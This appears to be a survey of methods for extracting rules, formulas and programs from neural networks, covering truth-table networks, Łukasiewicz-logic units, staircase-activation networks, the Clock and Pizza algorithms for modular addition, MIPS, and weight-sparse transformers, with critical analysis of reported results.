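Most tasks come without an expert's rules, and an ordinary network's weights start at random. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore tried to create the groups during training. They used soft weight-sharing, a method that Nowlan and Hinton had designed to help networks generalise. It adds a penalty to the prediction error:

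−Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(wᵢ; μⱼ, σⱼ)

Each N is a bell curve with centre μⱼ and width σⱼ, and πⱼ is the share of weights that belong to it. A weight wᵢ adds little to the penalty if it lies near the centre of a narrow curve. Training moves the weights and the curves at the same time, so it also determines where the groups lie. L1 and L2 penalties, by contrast, pull every weight towards zero.

Craven and Shavlik then extracted rules with Towell and Shavlik's method, which had previously succeeded only on knowledge-based networks. The rules generalised better than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and Craven and Shavlik call them "reasonably comprehensible". This is evidence that a change in training can replace the expert's rules. But the comparison with C4.5 doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the effects of the network and the extraction method.

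### Units small enough to list completely

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, limit each unit of a truth-table network to at most nine inputs and make every input and output 0 or 1. Nine inputs have 512 combinations, so a program can run the unit on every one and record the outputs in a truth table. The unit can contain hidden layers, and its weights can be any real numbers and don't need to be equal, because the table records only the unit's inputs and outputs.

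A unit with three inputs shows the whole procedure. Suppose it contains two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
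| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The four rows with output 1 give four clauses of three conditions each. A standard procedure, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, merges rows that differ in a single input and finds the shortest DNF. Here it returns "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)", which has four conditions instead of twelve.

Knowledge about the inputs can shorten the rule further. Let x₁ mean "born in the US", x₂ "born in the UK" and x₃ "went to university". Nobody is born in both countries, so the last two rows of the truth table never occur and the algorithm can assign either output to each. If it sets both to 1, the rule becomes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". Benamira and colleagues call such rows "don't care terms".

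Benamira and colleagues' network slides each unit along the list of inputs, like a convolutional filter, and each position gives a separate rule. A final layer adds up the rules' outputs. Each unit's output is a step function, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and ordinary training can't determine how to adjust the weights. They therefore use straight-through estimation, which applies the step when computing the output but ignores it when calculating how to change the weights.

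Adding layers inside a unit doesn't lengthen its table, which has 2ⁿ rows for n inputs regardless of depth. But when units are stacked, a second-layer unit that reads nine first-layer units can depend on as many as 81 original inputs. Its complete table would be far too long, and substituting the first layer's rules into the second layer's would multiply clauses, as it does in DeepRED.

The restrictions had little effect on accuracy. On three yes-or-no tasks, the large version of the network matched or slightly exceeded an ordinary deep network's AUC (for example, 0.906 against 0.902 for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year). On a diabetes task with several classes, the large version's accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary network.

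The inputs need considerable preparation. The 14 features of the income data become 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the 24 features of a data set on home-equity loans become 330. A unit can combine only inputs that fall within the same window, so the order of the columns may affect which rules the network can learn.

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting inputs doesn't suit ordinary networks for tabular data, whose units read every feature. Its method keeps all the connections and gives each unit a learned polynomial as its activation function. The polynomial's turning points divide the range of the unit's weighted sum into intervals on which the output only rises or only falls, and these intervals provide the conditions for rules. The rule-based version loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and its conditions concern weighted sums of many inputs instead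 of yes-or-no questions.

### Exact rules that nobody could read

One small truth-table network for the income task was 83.6% accurate and could be written as four rules, each a diagram that fits in a few lines. One rule could subtract a point depending on whether a person was born in Mexico, Peru or Nicaragua, which Benamira and colleagues give as a reason not to use the model in South America. They then raised accuracy to 84.6% by editing the rules by hand and adding a fifth.

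Other truth-table networks produce much longer sets of rules. The table compares two versions of these networks with a generalised linear model, which learns a weighted sum of simple rules directly from the data. The full version has ordinary weights in its final layer, while the compact version has only a few non-zero weights there, all equal to 1. Size is the total number of logical terms in all the rules.

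| Task | Model | Accuracy | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Full | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 |
| | Compact | 66.4% | 13 | 155 |
| | Linear model | 68.5% | 16 | 20 |
| Income | Full | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 |
| | Compact | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| | Linear model | 85.2% | 16 | 23 |
| Home-equity loans | Full | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
| | Compact | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |
| | Linear model | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |

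The full network for home-equity loans translates easily into rules, but the result has over 100,000 terms. The design makes the rules long. A table with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows. On average, half of them have output 1, and each of those contributes n conditions, so a rule has about n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions before simplification, or about 2,304 for nine inputs.

The compact version is 1/180 as long and only 0.6 percentage points less accurate, so restricting the last layer seems to have made the rules much easier to read. But each model's settings were chosen by a search, so the two versions may also differ in other ways.

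Benamira and colleagues concede that the linear model balances accuracy and size better. But it can't handle more than two classes, and it failed to finish on two genetic datasets with more than 20,000 features each. The truth-table networks for those datasets gave 1,064 and 9,472 rules.

Shortening the rules can also make them less exact. Filling in impossible rows is harmless, but a second step merges units whose outputs have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9, and such units can still disagree on some inputs. After both steps, accuracy stayed the same on reoffending but fell from 84.6% to 84.2% on income and from 57.4% to 56.5% on diabetes. Some answers must have changed on those two tasks, so their shortened rules no longer have 100% fidelity to the original network.

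### Units as formulas of many-valued logic

A truth table needs inputs that are either 0 or 1. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, allows any degree of truth between them:

| Expression | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x and y | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| x or y | min(1, x + y) |
| if x then y | min(1, 1 − x + y) |

The operations of Łukasiewicz logic match the ordinary logical operations when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Between those values they are piecewise linear, as is a unit whose activation function leaves totals between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative totals to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1. If all the weights of such a unit are 1, -1 or 0, some biases make it compute a logical formula. With p positive and n negative weights, a bias of 1 − p makes it an "and" of its inputs, and a bias of n makes it an "or". In both formulas, inputs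 with negative weights are negated.

A unit with the total a + b − c − 1 has two positive weights and a bias of 1 − 2 = −1, so it computes "a and b and not c". If a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the unit outputs 0.4. The definitions in the table give the same result, since "a and b" is 0.7, "not c" is 0.7, and joining them with "and" gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

With a bias of 1, the same unit would compute "a or b or not c". A bias of 0 fits neither pattern, but for inputs of 0 and 1 the unit is then on when at least two of a, b and "not c" are true. Carlos Leandro's extraction method splits such a unit into pairs of inputs and keeps the formula that comes closest. One candidate is "(a or b) and not c", which is wrong on one of the eight input combinations, the one where all three inputs are on. Leandro scores similarity as e raised to minus the average error, which gives 0.88 here. The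 M-of-N rule "2 of {a, b, not c}" would have been exact, so the error comes from the choice of rule language.

The formulas can also mislead someone who reads them as ordinary logic. Three conditions that are each 0.6 true give an "and" of max(0, 1.8 − 2) = 0, because their shortfalls from 1 are added together, while the reader might expect a middling value.

Leandro first published the method in 2009. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) states that the restrictions reduce what a network can learn "without drastically damaging the learning performance". A companion paper, *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2016), applies the method to mushroom data and finds that some units match a formula directly while others only approximate one.

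### Driving weights to integers

Training changes weights gradually, and nothing in the process makes them stop at -1, 0 or 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, September 2026) compared three ways of making them stop at these values.

- *Levenberg–Marquardt* training takes large, carefully calculated steps, while a smooth function pulls the weights towards whole numbers near the end. It may or may not reach them. Leandro also corrected an error in the 2009 version that had made some weights grow out of control.
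- *Straight-through estimation* rounds every weight to -1, 0 or 1 whenever the network computes an answer, but keeps an unrounded copy for training to adjust.
- *Proximal regularisation* adds λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σ w²(1 − w²) to the prediction error. The first part is an L1 penalty. The second is zero at -1, 0 and 1 and largest near ±0.71, so it pushes weights away from the values in between.

The last two always end in whole numbers because training finishes by rounding.

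Leandro combined the first method with residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input, h, to its output, F, and make deep networks easier to train. The unit that joins the two paths has two inputs, each with a weight of 1. With a bias of -1 it is an "and", with a bias of 0 it is an "or", and with any other whole-number bias its output never changes. Leandro proves that this holds whatever the layer computes. The guarantee is limited because "F and h" is no easier to understand than F, and the weights that produce F are unrestricted.

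Each method ran ten times on six tasks. Three of them, MONK-1 to MONK-3, are artificial tasks about robots described by features such as body shape and jacket colour.

| Task | Levenberg–Marquardt with shortcuts | Runs that reached integers | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 6 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
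| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 0 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

These accuracies are poor. For comparison, TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% on heart disease. On five of the six tasks, proximal regularisation gave the same accuracy in all ten runs because the networks gave the same answer for every input. On MONK-2, Levenberg–Marquardt was less accurate on average than always giving that single answer.

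The training methods also differed less clearly than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs of Levenberg–Marquardt was more than 20 percentage points on each MONK task. The reported p-values support only two differences, both on MONK-3, where the other two methods outperformed proximal regularisation.

Whole-number weights don't guarantee a correct formula either. In a preliminary test, Leandro trained networks on the truth tables of two known formulas. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered the exact function in one of ten runs for "x₁ and (if x₃ then x₆)" and in five of ten for the other formula. The other two methods always reached whole-number weights, but their networks gave many wrong answers.

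The evidence on residual connections comes from one comparison, on heart disease data. No Levenberg–Marquardt run reached whole-number weights without these shortcuts, but nine out of ten did with them. Leandro attributes this to the fixed weights in the joining units, which leave fewer weights that have to reach whole numbers independently. On breast cancer data, no run reached whole-number weights, even with shortcuts. The experiments didn't vary the number of residual blocks, so they can't show whether it is easier or harder to read rules from a deeper network than from a shallow one.

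Leandro reports how many runs reached whole numbers, but not how many units match a formula exactly. The best evidence on exact matches is that only one network in all the experiments, a Levenberg–Marquardt run on MONK-3, was fully readable. Its formula is true unless the robot has a certain body shape or a certain jacket colour, and it is 97.2% accurate. On the same task, the units inside the straight-through and proximal networks needed approximate formulas.

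Depth did not contribute to that one success. The network had a single residual block, and both of its paths carried the same value, y, so the unit joining them computed "y and y", which equals y when y is 0 or 1.

The paper doesn't compare the lengths of formulas from different designs. It does print one more formula, for heart disease, which came from proximal regularisation. It uses only five of 22 inputs and has a stated accuracy of 85.0%, but in the results table all ten runs of that method on heart disease have an accuracy of 60.0%. The formula would also be a second fully readable one. Unless it came from a run outside the table, the figures can't all be right.

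### Step-like units in the first layer

Guido Bologna's networks restrict only the first hidden layer. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, connect each first-layer unit to a single input variable and use a curve cut into 50 flat steps as its activation function. Later layers receive only the height of the step that each variable's value falls on. Two examples whose values fall on the same steps therefore get the same output, however many layers follow.

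As a result, the network divides its input space into boxes, and every border is a threshold on one input, such as "pixel 300 is above 0.4". An ordinary rule can describe these borders exactly, but not the slanted borders of a ReLU network. But a network for 784-pixel images has about 39,200 possible thresholds, so nobody could list all the boxes.

To find which thresholds matter, the extraction method counts how many training examples would get a different answer on the other side of each one. It then grows a tree that tests the most important thresholds first, turns each path into a rule and removes every condition that it can without changing an answer on the training data. Fidelity is therefore 100% on the training examples by construction, but it can be lower on new inputs.

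The staircase makes training harder because its steps, like those of a truth-table unit, are flat and provide no gradient. Bologna and Hayashi calculate the weight changes as if the staircase were a smooth curve, and use the real staircase to decide when to stop training. The networks still learned well, and a deep one reached 98.6% accuracy on all ten MNIST digits.

### Deep networks compared with ensembles

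The same extraction method works at any depth, so Bologna and Hayashi could compare a deep network with ensembles, which combine the answers of several shallow networks. They trained both to distinguish the digits 5 and 8. The deep network had four hidden layers, and each network in the ensembles had two. In a bagged ensemble, every network trains on a random selection of the training examples. In an arced ensemble, later networks train on more of the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

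| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged ensemble | 99.53% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 262 | 7.4 |
| Arced ensemble | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 886 | 7.5 |
| Deep network | 99.99% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 879 | 7.7 |

The deep network needed about as many rules as the arced ensemble, and the small differences in the number and length of their rules are not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the deep network was also a single network rather than an ensemble, and its layers were first trained as autoencoders.

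The two ensembles isolate the effect of training better, because they had the same architecture and differed only in how training selected examples. Arcing produced more than three times as many rules as bagging. On a breast-cancer task it produced twice as many, 25.2 compared with 12.5, and the arced ensemble was slightly less accurate.

Bologna and Hayashi conclude that more complex models are harder to approximate with rules. The training accuracies suggest, more specifically, that the difficulty comes from fitting unusual examples. The arced ensemble and the deep network fitted almost every training example, including the oddest-looking digits, and each exception may need its own rule. Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers used only 1,000 training examples and stopped training early, the deep network gave 66 rules and the bagged ensemble 47, so most of the gap disappeared.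 Deep networks trained on the harder task of distinguishing three digits needed only 678 rules on average, with a training accuracy of 99.47%. However, the smaller training set also left fewer examples for the rules to cover, which would have shortened both rule sets anyway.

Many of the rules add little to accuracy. A deep network trained on 12,056 examples to recognise the digit 0 gave 832 rules with 6,066 conditions in total, and the rules were 96.7% accurate. One trained on 1,500 examples gave 54 rules with 254 conditions, and these rules were 96.1% accurate.

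### Staircases in image networks

In 2025, Bologna's group applied the idea to larger image networks. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues first train a small network to predict an image's class from a patch of 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels. The patch probabilities and the original pixels then pass through a staircase layer into a network based on VGG-16, a standard design for images. The rules can therefore refer to patches as well as pixels. One rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look enough like part of a 0 and one pixel to be dark. It covers 3,362 training images and makes no errors on them or on the test images.

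| | Handwritten digits | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of plain VGG-16 | 99.56% | 92.87% | 92.89% |
| Accuracy with staircase layer and patches | 99.61% | 92.65% | 92.46% |
| Accuracy of rules | 98.82% | 72.79% | 86.21% |
| Fidelity of rules | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.13% | 24.42% | 16.01% |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
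| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The design hardly affects the networks' accuracy, although each figure for the new design comes from a single run. Each rule is short, but there are far too many to read. Reading the CIFAR-10 rules at one a minute would take more than 370 hours, and extracting them took 52 hours on 48 processors. Boutay and colleagues used the same settings for digits and for CIFAR-10, so the twelvefold difference in the number of rules comes from the task. Digits are usually centred and similar in size, while a cat can appear anywhere in a picture and in any pose.

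The fidelity figures also overstate how often the rules agree with the network, because an image that no rule covers counts as agreement. The CIFAR-10 rules agree with the network on only 69% of the images they cover. Each rule covers an average of about six of the 50,000 training images, so the rule set is partly a list of memorized cases.

One rule for trucks requires a certain probability that a patch shows part of a frog, probably because of the colours at the front of the truck. The patch network that supplies this probability classifies only a third of CIFAR-10 patches correctly. It also has no staircase layer, so the rules cannot explain why it detects a frog there.

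## Arithmetic and algorithmic tasks where the learned rule depends on the design

Every network that adds whole numbers without mistakes computes the same function, so a pedagogical method would return the same description for all of them, even if they reach the sum in different ways. Researchers who study small arithmetic networks therefore extract the procedure each network uses, as a formula or a program, and some have found that it changes with the network's design.

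### A formula for modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 ReLU units, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the others for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

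The network gives each possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the scores for a + b are approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each αₖ is a constant. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One cosine wouldn't be enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. With k = 35 the same wrong answer gets -0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 does well on both (0.994 and 0.961), and the network needs further frequencies to exclude it.

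To compute a cosine, the network places each input on a circle, with k setting how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. It then combines the two positions using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do that because it multiplies information about the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs.

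The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. A good fit doesn't prove that the network uses the formula, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its test loss, which rises as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formula replaces the scores | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
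| Scores keep only the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Last layer receives only the ten directions that carry the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Last layer receives everything except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss sharply. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would raise the average loss to at least 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the network and the formula must both be right on every test pair. The formula therefore has 100% fidelity on these pairs, but so does the rule "add the numbers". Only the experiments that altered the network's internal values show that the formula also describes how the network finds its answers.

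Four more networks with the same design but different starting weights each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. The starting weights affected the rule's constants but not its form.

### Weight decay decides whether there is a formula to extract

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They divide training into three stages, in which the network memorised its training pairs over the first 1,400 passes, built the circuit for the formula by about pass 9,400, and removed the memorised answers by about pass 14,000. The formula needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it.

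Without weight decay or other regularisation, the network never generalised, and the circuit did not appear to form. An extraction method applied to that network could find little more than a table of memorised pairs, even though the architecture and data were the same. The strength of the decay affected the speed of learning, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. It states that weaker decay slows generalisation, yet gives 3,000 passes for the weakest setting and 20,000 for the strongest.

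No network generalised when trained with an L1 penalty. Nanda and colleagues suspect that L1 concentrates the computation in a few units, while the formula requires spreading it over many. Schaaf and colleagues had found that L1 penalties often made decision trees more faithful, so a penalty that helps with one kind of rule can prevent a network from learning another.

Networks trained with dropout generalised but were harder to describe. With a 20% dropout rate, the formula needed eight or nine frequencies and accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variation in the scores. With a 50% rate, it needed five to seven and accounted for 86% to 89%.

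A network that doesn't work can still contain traces of the procedure. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks without attention that failed to generalise because their training data contained so many wrong labels. Idealised networks built from the wave patterns in their weights were 95.8% accurate, while the trained networks were 0.40% accurate. If both figures refer to the same pairs, the idealised and trained networks agree on at most 4.6% of them. Although the extracted procedure describes the contents of the weights well, it is a very poor description of the network's behaviour.

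### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the transformer can lead it to a different procedure. They call the one that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, because it adds angles. The other, the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and then doubles that point's angle. On a 12-hour dial, with angles measured clockwise from 12, the two work like this:

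| Sum | Angles of the inputs | Clock: add the angles | Pizza: average the points | Pizza: double the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 90° and 150° | 240°, which is 8 | 120° | 240°, which is 8 |
| 9 + 11 | 270° and 330° | 600°, the same as 240°, which is 8 | 300° | 600°, the same as 240°, which is 8 |
| 1 + 7 | 30° and 210° | 240°, which is 8 | centre of the dial | no angle |
| 2 + 8 | 60° and 240° | 300°, which is 10 | centre of the dial | no angle |

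The Pizza doesn't need to multiply the inputs. Averaging is a weighted sum, and absolute values are enough to double an angle t approximately:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The drawback is that the Pizza fails when the inputs lie opposite each other. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both averages fall on the centre of the dial. The scores for one circle show the same weakness:

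- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the averaged point's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 3 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on a dial with 59 numbers. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks handle these nearly opposite pairs by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. One network's circles included k = 3 and k = 17. Two inputs that are ten apart are almost opposite on the k = 3 circle, where their average is only 0.03 from the centre. On the k = 17 circle they are about 43° apart, and their average is 0.93 from the centre.

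The same network also had a second set of circles with twice the angle between neighbours. On a 12-hour dial with doubled angles, 1 and 7 both fall at 60°, and so does their average. The network gives its highest score to the opposite direction, 240°, which is 8 on an ordinary dial. This method fails for numbers that are close together, which the main circles handle well. By the end of training, removing the extra circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

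To identify the procedure, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time. In a transformer with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. This transformer's accuracy with one circle also fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, whereas an ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

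A formula with one more factor than the Clock formula describes the network with constant attention almost perfectly. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula and its 75% fit might wrongly conclude that constant attention makes a network hard to describe.

### Attention strength and width

Ordinary attention weights depend on the inputs, while constant attention gives every input the same weight. Zhong and colleagues blended the two:

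attention used = r × learned attention + (1 − r) × constant attention

Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with values of r between 0 and 1. The networks learned the Pizza at low values and the Clock at high values, with a sharp change in between. The change came at a higher r in wider networks. They also found a transformer of width 1,024 that learned the Pizza with fully ordinary attention, though it took several tries. They suggest that this is because extra width makes the ReLU layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

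Attention strength and width therefore changed which procedure the network learned, although every network in the comparison was 100% accurate on unseen pairs. This differs from most of the earlier comparisons, where changing the design made a similar rule longer, shorter or harder to find.

The result covers only the minority of networks that placed the numbers on clear circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those procedures for later study. Greater depth seems to make a simple formula less likely, but the test for circles was strict. A network that combined several circles could fail it and still use something like the Clock. Nanda and colleagues analysed five two-layer transformers, and their cosine formula accounted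 for 84% to 92% of the variation in the scores.

Even the way a network joins its two inputs can matter. In simple networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues found that placing the two input vectors end to end was much less likely to produce circles than adding them.

### One procedure or several

Later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets several small dials replace a large one. To add 3 and 5 on a 12-hour dial, one can find that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 8.

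A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that each unit instead responds to a band of answers that lie close together on one circle. Another circle arranges the answers in a different order, so its bands group them differently. With enough circles, only one answer lies in all the active bands. They prove that the number of circles needed to single out one answer clearly grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size.

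They tested this on transformers and plain feedforward networks, both with one to four layers. In the first layer of every design, a wave with a single frequency described nearly all the units well, and replacing the units with these waves usually left accuracy unchanged. To describe the later layers of the transformers, they also needed waves that depend on the sum a + b, which the feedforward networks did not require.

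Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of circuits by studying all the units that share a frequency as a group. They report that constant and learned attention produce representations of the same shape, and conclude that the two designs implement the same algorithm. The two papers share their lead authors, so the second is not independent confirmation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach, but only in its review of earlier work.

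Other kinds of networks also represent numbers as waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports this for recurrent networks, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports it for two-layer fully connected networks.

Whether architecture changes the rule therefore depends on how detailed the rule has to be. "Find the answer that fits the bands on every circle" may describe all these networks. McCracken and colleagues compare this rule to a search algorithm that two programmers implement with different data structures, and they accept that the Clock and the Pizza compute their features with very different circuits. Some uses still require the more detailed description. For example, predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing a circle requires knowing whether the Pizza's extra factor is present.

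McCracken and colleagues also found an effect of architecture that remains under their unified account. A feedforward network with one hidden layer and a separate input for every number learns all the available frequencies, 29 for a dial with 59 numbers. With a second hidden layer, or a trainable layer that converts each number into a vector, the network learns far fewer. Earlier studies of networks with such a trainable layer had found between three and seven. A formula with one cosine per frequency is much shorter for these networks, so added depth simplifies the description here. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the number of frequencies drops.

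### From recurrent networks to Python programs

Extracting the formulas for modular addition took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of rules from small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, first clusters the hidden vectors, as automaton extraction does. It then tries to express the clusters' positions as whole numbers or bits. For example, if a network with one hidden unit produces the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each is 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2, so MIPS converts them to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas that update these numbers at each step and puts them into a Python program. A program can keep a running total in one variable, while an automaton would need a separate state for every possible total.

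In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, the output and the carry. The extracted program sets the output to 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits (the two digits and the old carry) are 1. It sets the new carry to 1 if at least two are, which is the "2 of 3" rule again. Michaud and colleagues proved that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make mistakes on strings longer than those it was tested on.

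Before extracting a rule, MIPS searches a space of about 75 million combinations of depths, widths and hidden-vector sizes for the smallest network that solves the task. It trains five networks for each combination it tries, moves to larger ones until a network makes no errors on the test data, and then searches back for a smaller one that also works. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one number in the hidden vector, and the largest network needed 81. To repeat the symbol from k steps earlier, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden numbers, just enough to store the current symbol and the previous k.

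The weights of even a minimal network usually look random, because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. MIPS therefore converts them to a standard form. Without this step, the program for adding the last five numbers had updates such as "next_a = -b + c + 190". After the conversion, each variable passed its value to the next, and the output was a + b + c + d + e. The random rotation in *Network Dissection* did the opposite, making units harder to name.

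MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had included only tasks that at least one network learned perfectly, so the 30 failures come from the extraction.

| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Parity of the last two or three bits, or of all bits so far | Parity of the last four bits |
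| Sum of the last two to seven numbers | Largest or smallest number so far |

They describe two main reasons why MIPS failed. In some networks, noise or curvature in the hidden values led MIPS to assign a few wrong whole numbers, and no simple formula fitted the resulting table. A small L1 penalty sometimes helped by lining up the grid of values with the hidden units. Other networks, such as those that report the most common number so far, stored information in continuous values, which MIPS can't represent.

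The paper doesn't explain why modulo 3 worked and larger moduli did not. The networks may have placed the running totals around a circle, as other recurrent networks do in modular addition. Five or more evenly spaced points on a circle generally don't fit a simple grid of whole numbers, but four do, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The preference for small networks may have caused some of the failures. A network with few hidden numbers may be more likely to pack several pieces of information into one continuous value, much as González and colleagues' pruned networks packed more logic into each remaining unit. Michaud and colleagues did not test this by extracting programs from larger networks trained on the same tasks.

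## Transformers trained with few non-zero weights

MIPS starts from the smallest network that can do a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained wide transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The networks learn to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of text) in Python code.

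A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer reads from these lists and adds to them. To move information between tokens, an attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the current token's list. Feedforward layers then process each token's list separately.

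### Holding weights at zero

Training starts with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are non-zero. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remains. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough, whereas González and colleagues permanently removed connections from trained networks. Gao and colleagues also limit the share of values active at once to about one in four.

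To find the part of the network that performs a task, they wrote 20 small tests, each a choice between two continuations. One asks whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a single value inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in a token's list. Switching a node off freezes it at its average over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and sets the switches to minimise

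task error + c · (number of nodes left on)

where c is a constant. The final selection must reach a fixed task error, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues call the remaining part a circuit and measure its size in edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes.

The task error measures the circuit's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the full network, since the circuit could reach the target in a different way.

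### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In the code for this task, a string opens with a bracket and a quotation mark that form one token, `("` or `('`. Two neurons in the circuit's first feedforward layer respond to this token, and an attention head in a later layer then carries the result to the end of the string.

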